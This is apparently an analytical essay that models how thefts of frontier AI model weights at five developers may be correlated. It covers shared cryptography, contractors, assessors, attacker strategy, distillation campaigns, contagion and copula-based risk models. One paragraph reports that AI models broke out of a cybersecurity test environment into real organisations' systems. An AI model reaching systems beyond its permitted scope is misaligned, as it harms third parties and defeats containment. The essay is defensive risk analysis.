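Almost every organisation relies on the same few cryptographic standards, so a break in one could expose all five developers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led US officials to urge a faster move to newer standards, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from the results on newer, lattice-based cryptography that Anthropic published that week.

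Depending on the standard, an attacker who breaks it might be able to read an intercepted connection, impersonate a server or forge the signature on a software update. To steal the weights, the attacker would still need to be in a position to intercept the data or deliver the update. All five developers can therefore be exposed to the same break while only some of them lose anything.

A stolen copy may also become usable only years after the theft. Suppose someone records an encrypted transfer of weights in 2026 and learns how to decrypt it in 2028. The theft counts for 2026, when the copy left the developer's control, even though the thief could not use it until 2028. If the thief had recorded transfers from several developers at different times, one discovery in 2028 would make all the copies usable at once.

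An assessor can't use public records to estimate how often such breaks occur, partly because whoever finds one may keep it secret. The practical course is to enter them as a separate item in the risk estimate, as nuclear analysts do with known dependencies, and to ask cryptographers for a range of frequencies.

### Staff and contractors

In a 2006 study of cyber insurance, Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria judged that insider attacks are barely correlated between firms. This is reasonable for ordinary employees, because an engineer with access to A's weights normally has no account at B, so stealing from A does not affect B.

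Known cases of staff taking secrets mostly fit this pattern. These two examples each concern material from one company. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems while he worked with companies in China. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

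Staff moves between developers create a weaker link. People who leave A for B should lose their access to A, but they still know how A organises its systems and where its defences were weak. Someone who later bribes or deceives them could learn about both companies. This knowledge goes out of date and is rarely enough for a theft without current access, so staff moves alone are a poor reason to assume strong dependence.

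Contractors are the clearest exception to the 2006 claim. A person or firm can work for several developers at once, and a developer may know little about a contractor's other clients. Mercor alone lists nearly five million experts, although most of them presumably produce training data and have no access to a model's weights. Restricted releases also give more people access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the 40 approved companies.

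A small overlap has a noticeable effect. Suppose A and B each have a 10% annual chance of theft, and in 0.5% of years a contractor who works for both steals from both. If the 10% already includes this route, the chance that both lose their weights in a given year is 1.4%, compared with 1% if the thefts were independent. The contractor accounts for only a twentieth of each developer's risk but raises the chance of a double theft by 40%.

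Stolen credentials can also make an outside attack look like an insider's. The LiteLLM malware collected employees' logins at many companies at once, so incidents that each company traces to an employee's account can share one outside cause. Low correlation is therefore a fair starting assumption for employees who knowingly steal, but not for every incident that involves an employee's account.

### Assessors

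Outside assessors also have access to several developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations with embedded assessors. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, so a compromise of METR would not necessarily expose Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights.

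This overlap is not evidence that METR or the developers have poor security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can't judge a developer's safety from public information alone and that auditors need deep access, including to model internals and staff. It also calls for them to examine information security, including the risk of model theft. To limit exposure, it suggests measures such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

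An assessor can therefore lower each developer's own risk while adding a small shared one. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of theft each year. They hire the same assessor, whose advice lowers each independent risk to 9%, but a thief now has a 0.1% chance each year of using the assessor's access to rob both. The chance of at least one theft falls from 19% to 17.3%, and the chance of two falls from 1% to 0.91%. Under these assumptions, a double theft becomes more likely than before only if the shared risk exceeds about 0.19%.

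If all five developers use that assessor, the chance of at least one theft falls from 41.0% to 37.7%, but the chance of five thefts rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. A government that wants one unstolen model as a fallback might prefer the assessor to have no standing access to one of the five, while anyone mainly worried about a first theft would want all five to use the assessor.

Assessors can also add to joint risk through mistakes in a testing environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identifies the partner as Irregular and says six of 141,006 test runs were affected, across three organisations.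 The models reached outside the test environment, and nobody broke in to steal weights. But an assessor that reused a faulty set-up for several developers would expose all of them to the same mistake.

### How many breaches come through third parties

General breach statistics give a rough idea of how common these routes are. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 30% of 12,195 confirmed breaches involved a third party, about double the share a year earlier. Verizon combined its own cases with those from other investigators and public disclosures, mostly for the year to October 2024. Its broad definition of third-party involvement includes flaws in a vendor's software as well as break-ins at a supplier. The report covers organisations of all kinds, few of which resemble a frontier AI developer.

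The 30% differs from a beta factor, which is the share of each organisation's risk that comes from a shock to all of them. Suppose 30% of each developer's 10% risk comes through third parties. If all of that share comes from one supplier whose failure always exposes all five developers, there is a common shock with a 3% annual probability. The chance of at least one theft is then 33.3%, and the chance of all five being stolen from is 3.0%. If each developer instead has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, those chances are 41.0% and 0.001%, the same as if there were no third parties.

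The number of third-party breaches a survey reports also depends on whether it counts victims or causes. In 2023 the Cl0p ransomware group exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and breached hundreds of organisations. A survey would record that campaign as hundreds of third-party breaches if it counted victims, but as one if it counted causes. Both counts omit organisations with the flaw that Cl0p didn't attack, and a thief looking for model weights would have chosen a different set of victims.

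## One attacker with several targets, and failures that spread

Shared suppliers help determine which developers a thief can reach, but the thief decides which to rob. Unlike an accident, a thief can go after every developer, stop after one success, or switch targets when a developer improves its security. The first theft may also put the other developers on guard. Some of these patterns make thefts coincide more often than they would by chance, and others less often.

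### A campaign against every developer

Suppose a state tries to rob all five developers in 20% of years and nobody tries in the other years. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others in the same year. Each developer's marginal probability of theft is then 10% a year, as before, but all the thefts fall in the years when the state attacks. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19.4%, compared with 41.0% if the thefts were independent. The chance of five thefts is 0.6%, about 600 times what it would be if they were independent.

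A campaign against five targets costs less than five separate operations. RAND (2024) notes that state attackers develop capabilities once and reuse them, so the extra cost of another attack can be very low. It also notes that attackers have a reason for restraint, because each use of a secret software flaw risks exposing one they might have used in other operations.

### An attacker who stops after one theft

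A thief who has stolen one advanced model may have little use for a similar one. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives, including removing a model's safety guardrails and using an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research. One stolen model could be enough for either purpose.

Suppose such a thief gets exactly one of the five models in 50% of years, and each developer is equally likely to be the victim. Each developer then has a 50% × 1/5 = 10% chance of theft, the same marginal as before. But the chance of at least one theft is 50%, the highest that these marginals allow. The independence formula gives 41.0%, which understates the risk by 9 percentage points. It also gives an 8.1% chance of two or more thefts, which never happen in this scenario.

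This is negative dependence, meaning that a theft at one developer makes a theft at another less likely. Learning that A's weights were stolen lowers B's probability of theft from 10% to zero, and learning that A got through the year without a theft raises it to 11.1%.

The independence formula's accuracy depends on whether the 10% is a developer's yearly chance of theft or the chance that an attempt on it succeeds. Suppose that each year the thief tries the five developers one at a time, in random order, and stops once an attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 12.9% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.871⁵, or 50%, so the thief gets a model in the other 50% of years. Each developer's marginal probability of theft is only 10%, because the thief sometimes succeeds elsewhere first. Entering 12.9% into the formula gives the correct 50% chance of at least one theft, but entering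 10% gives 41.0%.

Experts could easily confuse these two figures. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed at a given type of attack, which is closer to the 12.9%. A record of how often developers lose their weights would show the 10%.

### Is negative dependence too rare to matter?

In most cases that cyber insurance covers, an attacker who succeeds against one firm probably still has reason to attack others. An insurer may cover thousands of firms, and criminals can extort money from one after another. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and each new infection was another chance to collect a ransom.

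Negative dependence is plausible among five developers of similar models. There are few targets, few attackers are capable of stealing from them, and an attacker who already has one model may gain little from a second. Nobody can check this against the record, because it contains no confirmed thefts.

Negative dependence also weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. If two unrelated thieves each want one model and choose their victims independently, B can still lose its weights after A has. With every marginal probability still at 10%, the chance of at least one theft is 44.7% with two such thieves and 41.6% with ten. The figure for ten is almost the same as under independence. Negative dependence therefore matters mainly when one or two attackers account for most of the risk.

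A group can also show both kinds of dependence. Suppose a thief takes just one of five developers' models in 47.5% of years and all five in another 0.5%. The correlation between any two developers is slightly negative, at −0.06, yet the chance of losing all five is 500 times what it would be if the thefts were independent.

| What happens, with every marginal at 10% | At least one theft | Two or more | All five |
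|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thefts | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.001% |
| Campaign against all five in 20% of years | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| One thief who takes exactly one model in 50% of years | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two unrelated thieves who each want one model | 44.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| One model in 47.5% of years, all five in 0.5% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The independence formula usually overstates the chance of at least one theft and understates the chance of five. In the bottom row it understates both, so the usual pattern depends on the attackers as well as on what the developers share.

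### When one developer hardens

A thief who wants any one of the models has a reason to target the developer that is easiest to rob. Suppose A improves its security enough that the thief never succeeds there. If the thief still gets a model in 50% of years, the other four developers' individual annual risks each rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the chance of at least one theft doesn't change. An assessor who set A's risk to zero and left the others at 10% would wrongly conclude that the group had become safer.

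A thief who can no longer target A may not be able to make up for it fully by attacking the other developers. If the thief tries each developer only once, with a 12.9% chance of success each time, removing A lowers the chance of at least one theft from 50% to 42.6%, and the probability of theft from each remaining developer rises only to 10.6%. How much risk moves to the others depends on whether the thief has the time and money for further attempts.

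This displacement differs from the other patterns because it changes the marginals, so those estimated before A's improvements no longer apply to B. Displacement matters most when someone uses a joint estimate to decide which developer should spend more on security.

### When one theft warns the others

A theft at A can also make B safer, if B learns of it in time to fix the same weakness. Suppose two developers each lose their weights in 10% of years and, without disclosure, both lose them in 5% of years. If the two thefts never happen at the same time, the first victim discloses quickly enough in 30% of cases, and such a disclosure always prevents the second theft, the chance of two thefts in a year falls from 5% to 3.5%.

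The chance of at least one theft stays at 15%, because a warning can't prevent the theft that prompts it. The warning weakens the positive dependence between the thefts but doesn't eliminate it. If each developer is equally likely to be the second victim, each one's marginal probability of theft falls to 9.25%, but a theft at one still implies a 38% chance of a theft at the other.

Developers already share some warnings. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company passes technical signs of such attacks to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Warnings of theft may still come too late, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

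Attackers can also plan for the possibility that one theft will alert the other developers. Banerjee expects developers to tighten security after a theft, which might leave attackers with only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A thief who wants one model would use that chance on the best target. A thief who wants several would have a reason to rob all the developers at once, before any of them could react. Expecting a warning can therefore produce negative dependence between thefts in the first case and positive dependence in the second.

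### Which attackers can threaten every developer

RAND's 2024 report sorts cyber operations by their resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

| Class | Resources for one operation, up to roughly | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
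| OC2 | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

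OC4 operations seem the most likely source of a campaign against all five developers. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 of them a year, so five would use less than 5% of one state's capacity. The same state runs only a handful of OC5 operations. Using five of those on similar models would leave little for anything else, so at that level the state has more reason to choose a single developer.

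The weaker classes of attacker are less of a threat to the developers as a whole. An insider usually has access to only one employer. A criminal group of ten people would struggle to run five operations of several months each in the same year, unless one flaw gave it access to several developers. Random attacks can reach every developer, but they work only against those that lack basic protection.

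RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop most operations of the class with the same number. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) reported that security assessments had placed both companies below level 3. If that is right, operations from OC3 upwards could threaten both, and an assessor should treat a capable attacker's chances against the two as related. The same method may not work on both, however, because level 3 requires dozens of measures and the two companies may lack different ones.

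No developer could rely on its defences against OC5. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have since begun to recruit from those agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes such efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What distillation campaigns show about attackers

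The clearest evidence that the same organisations target several developers comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused at least four of the six firms of targeting more than one developer. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, which come from four different developers, and that Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI extracted capabilities from both Claude and GPT. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* puts the number of US models allegedly targeted by Moonshot alone at 18.

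In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI and Google also disclosed extraction campaigns that month, according to Just Security. By September, Anthropic's count had risen to seven China-based laboratories (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026)). China has dismissed the US claims (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). AI companies also use distillation for legitimate purposes.

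Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also reports that when it banned one account, another took its place. Both are examples of an attacker switching targets, although they involve models and accounts at a single developer.

The pattern of distillation is still a poor guide to how thefts of weights would coincide. A distiller can question several models at once through accounts that look like ordinary customers' and combine the answers in one set of training data, so success with Claude doesn't make GPT less useful. A thief has to break into each developer separately and may gain little from a second model. The firms in the advisory are also AI companies, which the agencies say Beijing tacitly encourages but doesn't direct, whereas a theft might be carried out by a state's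 intelligence service.

An assessor should check that experts have left distillation out of the 10%. RAND's report covers copying a model's behaviour as well as stealing the model, so distillation is one of its 38 types of attack. An expert who works from that list might give a much higher figure.

### Failures that spread

Apart from the thief's choice, one theft can affect the next through spread, in which a failure at one organisation itself raises the probability of failure at another. For example, A's systems might hold passwords that also work at B. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws could help the thief break into the next developer.

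Insurance researchers separate spread from shared weaknesses. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, divide cyber risks into three types:

- Idiosyncratic risks affect one firm independently of the others, such as an internal error.
- Systematic risks come from weaknesses that several firms share, such as the same software.
- Systemic risks come from contagion between connected firms, or from strategic interaction.

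The first two types correspond to a developer's own causes and to common causes. The systemic type includes failures that spread. It could also include a thief's choices, but the players in the strategic models that Awiszus and colleagues survey are firms, insurers and regulators.

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, use "systemic" differently. They call a cloud failure systemic if it affects much or all of an insurer's portfolio, even if it doesn't spread from one customer to another. Awiszus and colleagues would presumably call that failure systematic. An assessor who borrows a figure for "systemic risk" needs to know which definition is behind it.

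One incident can involve both a common cause and spread. The attack on TanStack in May 2026 reached OpenAI and Mistral through software that both had installed, which is a common cause. Malicious packages then went out under Mistral's name, which is spread. Outsiders reportedly took information from Mercor and used it to find Claude Mythos, which would be another case of spread, from a supplier to its customer.

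### Two organisations with spread

Suppose A and B each have an independent 10% chance of failing directly, meaning the failure doesn't spread from the other. If only one fails directly, the failure has a 20% chance of spreading to the other.

- Neither fails directly in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of years. With no first failure, nothing can spread, so the chance of at least one failure is 19%.
- Both fail directly in 1% of years. Exactly one fails directly in 18%, and in a fifth of those years (3.6%) the failure spreads. The chance that both fail is 4.6%.
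- A fails directly in 10% of years. In another 9%, only B fails directly, and a fifth of those failures reach A. A's marginal is 10% + 1.8%, or 11.8%, and so is B's.

Awiszus and colleagues' general formula gives the same marginal probability. An organisation avoids failure only if it escapes both a direct failure and spread from every other organisation. Here, the chance of escaping spread from the other organisation is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.98, so the probability of failing is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8%.

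An assessor who treats the two marginals of 11.8% as independent gets 1 − 0.882², or 22.2%, for the probability of at least one failure, but the correct figure is 19%. The estimate is too high because the marginals already include failures that spread from the other organisation, and the formula counts these as extra chances of a first failure. Assuming independence also gives a probability of only 1.4% that both fail, less than a third of the correct 4.6%.

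The error grows with the number of organisations. If five developers each have a 10% direct risk, and each direct failure has a 20% chance of reaching any other developer, each developer's marginal risk rises to 17.0%. Treating those risks as independent gives a 60.6% chance of at least one theft, but the correct figure is 41.0%, the same as without spread.

The chance of losing all five is 0.6% if only direct failures can spread, and 4.3% if every new victim can also pass the failure on, with the same 20% chance each time. Awiszus and colleagues criticise many strategic models for leaving out this step-by-step spread.

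Outcomes alone aren't enough to tell whether failures at two organisations are linked by spread or by a common cause. A shared flaw could also give each organisation an 11.8% chance of failing and a 4.6% chance that both fail. But the two cases respond differently to attempts to reduce the risk. Cutting the connection that lets failures spread lowers each organisation's chance of failing to 10% and leaves the chance of at least one failure at 19%. Replacing the shared flaw with equally dangerous separate flaws leaves each organisation's chance at 11.8% and raises the chance of at least one failure to 22.2%.

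### Protection that depends on the neighbours

Spread also affects each organisation's incentive to spend on security. In a 2003 paper, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal called this problem interdependent security. One of their examples is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also carries bags transferred from an airline that doesn't.

Suppose a theft costs its victim $100 million, and a developer can pay to remove its direct risk but not the risk of a theft spreading from the other developer. If B has paid, A's protection lowers its risk from 10% to zero, which saves it an average of $10 million a year. If B hasn't paid, A's risk falls only from 11.8% to 2%, which saves $9.8 million. At a price of $9.9 million a year, each developer gains from paying only if the other pays too. Both could stay unprotected and each lose an average of $11.8 million a year,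 although they would be better off if both paid.

A's protection also benefits B. If B is unprotected, A's protection lowers B's risk from 11.8% to 10%. That saves B $1.8 million, but A has no financial reason to consider this saving. Insurance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In most of the models that Awiszus and colleagues survey, insurance gives firms no extra reason to protect themselves, and some firms buy it instead of better security.

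Security spending at A can lower B's risk by making it harder for a thief to reach B through A's systems. It can also raise B's risk through displacement, since a thief who gives up on A may turn to B. To predict the overall effect, an assessor has to judge which of these routes to B is more likely.

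## Hidden factors that move every organisation's risk

An assessor who can't judge which route a thief would take may also not know how capable the thieves are. Their skill affects all five developers, so it is a hidden factor, an unobserved quantity that raises or lowers every organisation's probability of theft together. A hidden factor makes thefts dependent even if the developers share no supplier and no theft spreads from one to another.

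### Two levels of risk

Suppose attackers are either weak or strong, with equal odds, and nobody knows which. If they are weak, each developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights during the year. If they are strong, each has an 18% chance. Each developer's marginal probability is the average of the two, which is 10%, as before.

Suppose also that thefts are independent once the attackers' strength is known. Under this assumption, called conditional independence, the assessor can calculate the joint estimate by applying the independence formula twice, once at 2% and once at 18%, and averaging the results.

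| | Independent, each at 10% | Weak attackers (2%) | Strong attackers (18%) | Average of weak and strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft | 41.0% | 9.6% | 62.9% | 36.3% |
| Two or more | 8.1% | 0.4% | 22.2% | 11.3% |
| All five | 0.001% | under 0.000001% | 0.019% | 0.009% |

An assessor who averages the two risks and puts the resulting 10% into the formula gets the left-hand column. Those figures overstate the chance of at least one theft by nearly 5 percentage points and understate the chance of five thefts by a factor of about nine.

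### What a first theft reveals

A theft at A is nine times as likely if the attackers are strong as if they are not, so learning of one raises the probability that they are strong from 50% to 90%. Each of the other four developers, including B, then has a 16.4% probability of theft in the same year (0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 2%). The chance that at least one of them loses its weights rises from 31.3% to 50.1%.

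B's defences and attackers are the same as before, and only the assessor's estimate has changed. Cutting every connection between A and B would therefore leave the estimate at 16.4%, whereas it would bring the figure back down if thefts spread from one organisation to another.

A second theft raises the estimate for the remaining developers to only 17.8%. By then the assessor is almost sure that the attackers are strong, and in this model no developer's risk can exceed 18%.

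A year without thefts also lowers the estimated risk. If none of the five developers has its weights stolen in a year, the probability that attackers were strong that year falls to 29%, and each developer's risk falls to 6.7%. But the assessor rarely knows that there was no theft. If the public hears of only 30% of thefts within the year, as in the earlier example of disclosure, a year without a disclosed theft lowers each developer's risk only to 9.0%.

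### Why the chance of at least one theft falls

If each of five developers has a risk of x, the chance that none fails is (1 − x)⁵. At 10% risk, this is 59.0%. Lowering the risk to 2% adds 31.3 percentage points, but raising it to 18% subtracts only 22.0, because some of the extra thefts happen in years that would have had a theft anyway. The average chance of no theft across the 2% and 18% levels is therefore higher than the chance at their average risk of 10%.

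This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that when a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Both (1 − x)ⁿ and xⁿ bend upwards between 0 and 1. With X for the unknown shared risk and E for an average:

E[(1 − X)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[X])ⁿ and E[Xⁿ] ≥ (E[X])ⁿ

Compared with independence, a shared hidden factor can't raise the chance of at least one failure (the first inequality) or lower the chance that every organisation fails (the second). With two or more organisations, both are equalities only if the risk doesn't vary.

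The result extends to developers with unequal risks if the factor moves all their risks in the same direction, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose thieves are equally likely to prefer A's model or B's, and the developer they prefer has an 18% risk while the other has 2%. Each developer's overall risk is still 10%. But both developers lose their weights in only 0.36% of years, compared with 1% under independence, and the chance of at least one theft is 19.6% instead of 19%.

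### A bad year or an unknown fact

The 2% and 18% can describe two different situations. In one, the attackers' strength changes, and they are strong in half of all years. In the other, their strength is a fixed fact that the assessor doesn't know. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, gives the example of a relief valve. How many times the valve operates before it fails is a matter of chance, but its true failure rate is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly.

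Whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on the question. The speed at which a crack spreads through a weld depends partly on how much copper is in the metal. That amount is a matter of chance for a weld picked at random, but someone could measure it in a particular weld. The NRC adds that on a subjective view of probability all uncertainty is epistemic.

For a single year the two situations give identical joint estimates. Over five years they come apart:

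| | Independent, each at 10% a year | Strength changes at random every year | Strength is fixed but unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft in one year | 41.0% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| At least one theft in five years | 92.8% | 89.5% | 69.5% |
| Every developer loses its weights at least once in five years | 1.2% | 2.1% | 4.9% |

If the attackers' strength changes every year, years with weak attackers and years with strong ones tend to balance out. If it is fixed, the attackers are weak for all five years or strong for all five, so a long run without thefts and a loss of all five models both become more likely.

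How long a theft remains informative also depends on whether the attackers' strength persists. If A loses its weights this year and the attackers' strength is fixed, next year's estimate for every developer with unchanged defences is 16.4%. If their strength changes at random, next year's estimate returns to 10%. The truth is probably in between. Awiszus and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, who found that the numbers of attacks in different periods are correlated.

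Research can settle an unknown fact, such as how strong the attackers are, but it can't prevent a bad year. If a study could establish the attackers' strength, the estimated one-year chance of at least one theft would change from 36.3% to either 9.6% or 62.9%. Someone deciding whether to pay for that study needs to see both figures, because 36.3% alone doesn't show how much the study could change the estimate.

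### State-of-knowledge correlation

State-of-knowledge correlation is nuclear analysts' term for dependence that comes from an unknown fact. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, trace the idea to Apostolakis and Kaplan's 1981 paper *Pitfalls in risk calculations*. Reliable components seldom fail, so a plant has too few failures of any one valve to estimate its failure rate. Analysts therefore pool the records of similar valves and give all of them the same rate. If that rate is too low, they underestimate the failure risk of every valve in the group.

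Suppose a leak requires n valves to fail, and the valves fail independently given their true failure probabilities. If those probabilities are separate unknowns, the analyst can multiply their averages. If they are one and the same unknown, X, the correct figure is the average of Xⁿ. Song and Kim measure the effect as a ratio:

R = E[Xⁿ] / (E[X])ⁿ

For the five developers, R is the factor of about nine in the first table. It arises because the developers share the uncertainty. If a separate coin toss decided whether each developer's risk was 2% or 18%, the chance of at least one theft would be 41.0% again, and the chance of five would be one in 100,000. The assessor therefore has to work out which part of the uncertainty is common to all five. The attackers' skill is the same unknown for all of them, but knowing whether A has configured its servers properly would not help much in judging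 B.

The effect shrinks as records accumulate. If X follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for failure rates, Song and Kim's formula for R is:

R = (1 + 1/α)(1 + 2/α)…(1 + (n − 1)/α)

By a common convention, α is the number of recorded failures plus a half. For US plants, the NRC reports 214 failures in 75,452 trials of emergency diesel generators and three in 713 trials of explosive valves. For five generators, R is 1.05, so the shared uncertainty hardly matters. R is 8.0 for five explosive valves, and it would be 945 for five components of a type with no recorded failures.

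AI developers have had no confirmed thefts of frontier weights, so they resemble the component with no recorded failures. The ratio of 945 doesn't carry over to them, though, because the gamma formula is accurate only when failures are rare. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of theft, no valid distribution can give a ratio above 10,000. Song and Kim's other distribution, the lognormal, can exceed that limit because it allows "probabilities" above 1. They consider an error factor of 5, meaning that the 95th percentile is five times the median. With the same average and variance, the gamma and the lognormal both give R = 2.6 for two components, but for five they give about 470 and 14,000 respectively. If thefts were independent, the chance of losing all five models would be one in 100,000. Multiplying that by 14,000 gives 14%, which is impossible when each model has only a 10% chance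 of being stolen.

The lecture also contains two warnings for anyone borrowing the method. Pooling data makes analysts more confident about plants in general, but not necessarily about the plant they are studying. The NRC also lists sabotage and terrorism among the known sources of incompleteness in plant risk studies. Nuclear practice therefore shows how to average over an unknown rate but does not supply a rate for deliberate attackers.

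### Letting the risk take any value

The beta-binomial model replaces the two-level simplification with a shared risk that can take any value from 0 to 100%, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Given that risk, organisations fail independently. The average risk is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two organisations' failures is 1 / (a + b + 1).

Updating is simple in this model. After k thefts in n observations of one developer each, the estimate for the next developer is:

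(a + k) / (a + b + n)

With a = 1.31 and b = 11.76, the estimate starts at 10% and rises to 16.4% after a theft at A, as in the two-level example. After thefts at both A and B, it is 22.0%, compared with 17.8% in the two-level example, because the risk is no longer capped at 18%. The chance that all five lose their weights is the product of the successive estimates (10%, 16.4%, 22.0%, 26.8% and 31.1%), which is 0.030%.

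The beta-binomial model in this form gives every organisation the same risk. The one-factor normal model avoids that limitation. It gives developer i a score made up of a shared part, Z, and a part of its own, εᵢ:

Scoreᵢ = √r × Z + √(1 − r) × εᵢ

Z and the εᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Z stands for the attackers' strength, and r, between 0 and 1, sets how much it matters. The developer loses its weights if its score exceeds a threshold tᵢ. For a developer with a 10% marginal probability the threshold is 1.28, which a standard normal draw exceeds 10% of the time, and a safer developer has a higher one. If the attackers' strength is z, the developer's risk is:

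pᵢ(z) = Φ((√r × z − tᵢ) / √(1 − r))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. If r is 0.18, a developer whose marginal probability is 10% has a risk of 0.9% when z is −2, 7.8% when z is 0 and 31.7% when z is 2. To get a joint probability, the assessor calculates it for each value of z as if failures were independent, then averages the results, weighted by the bell curve.

The r in this formula is the correlation between scores, not between thefts. An r of 0.18 gives a correlation between thefts of only 0.07, the same as in the two-level example. An assessor who takes a correlation from one study and enters it in another model can easily confuse the two kinds of correlation.

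### Copulas and tail dependence

Both models build the dependence and the marginals together. A copula, written C, separates them. It is a function that takes the marginal probabilities and returns a joint one, so for two developers:

P(both fail) = C(p₁, p₂)

Under independence, C multiplies its inputs. The Gaussian copula comes from normal scores like those above. If every pair of scores has the same positive correlation, this copula gives the same results as the one-factor normal model, but an assessor can instead give each pair its own correlation.

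The t copula starts with the same scores and divides all of them by one shared random number. When that number is small, every score becomes extreme, some high and others low. This happens more often when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. Because the scores share a divisor, failures are dependent even when the scores have zero correlation.

The two copulas differ most for rare events. A copula has tail dependence if the chance that B fails given that A has failed stays above some positive level as their marginal failure probabilities, kept equal, approach zero. The t copula has tail dependence, but the Gaussian copula doesn't unless the scores are perfectly correlated. The table compares a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.18 and a t copula with four degrees of freedom and a correlation of zero.

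| Marginal probability of each | B fails given that A has failed, Gaussian | B fails given that A has failed, t |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 8.1% |
| Approaching zero | 0% | 7.6% |

At 10% the copulas are practically indistinguishable, and no amount of data on A and B would distinguish them, because the events are yes-or-no. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, note that more than one copula generally fits the same joint distribution of such events. For two developers at 10%, the joint distribution depends only on the copula's value at C(0.1, 0.1), and many copulas share that value.

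The choice of copula starts to matter when an assessor reuses it after the developers' individual risks change. If both developers improve their security until each has a 0.1% risk, an assessor who keeps the Gaussian copula would put the chance that both suffer a theft at six in a million, while one who keeps the t copula would put it at 81 in a million.

### The same pairs, different answers for all five

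The same problem is clearer with five developers that each have a 10% chance of losing their weights each year. In every row below except the first, a given pair of developers both lose their weights in about 1.6% of years. The last row uses a shock that hits all five, as in the beta-factor model, and has a 0.78% chance of occurring in any year.

| Model | Next developer's risk after one theft | After two | After three | After four | At least one theft | All five |
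|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 0.001% |
| Two levels, 2% or 18% | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 36.3% | 0.009% |
| t copula | 16.3% | 21.0% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 36.8% | 0.023% |
| Beta-binomial | 16.4% | 22.0% | 26.8% | 31.1% | 36.7% | 0.030% |
| Gaussian copula | 16.4% | 22.7% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 36.8% | 0.036% |
| Common shock | 16.4% | 52.6% | 91.6% | 99.2% | 39.1% | 0.78% |

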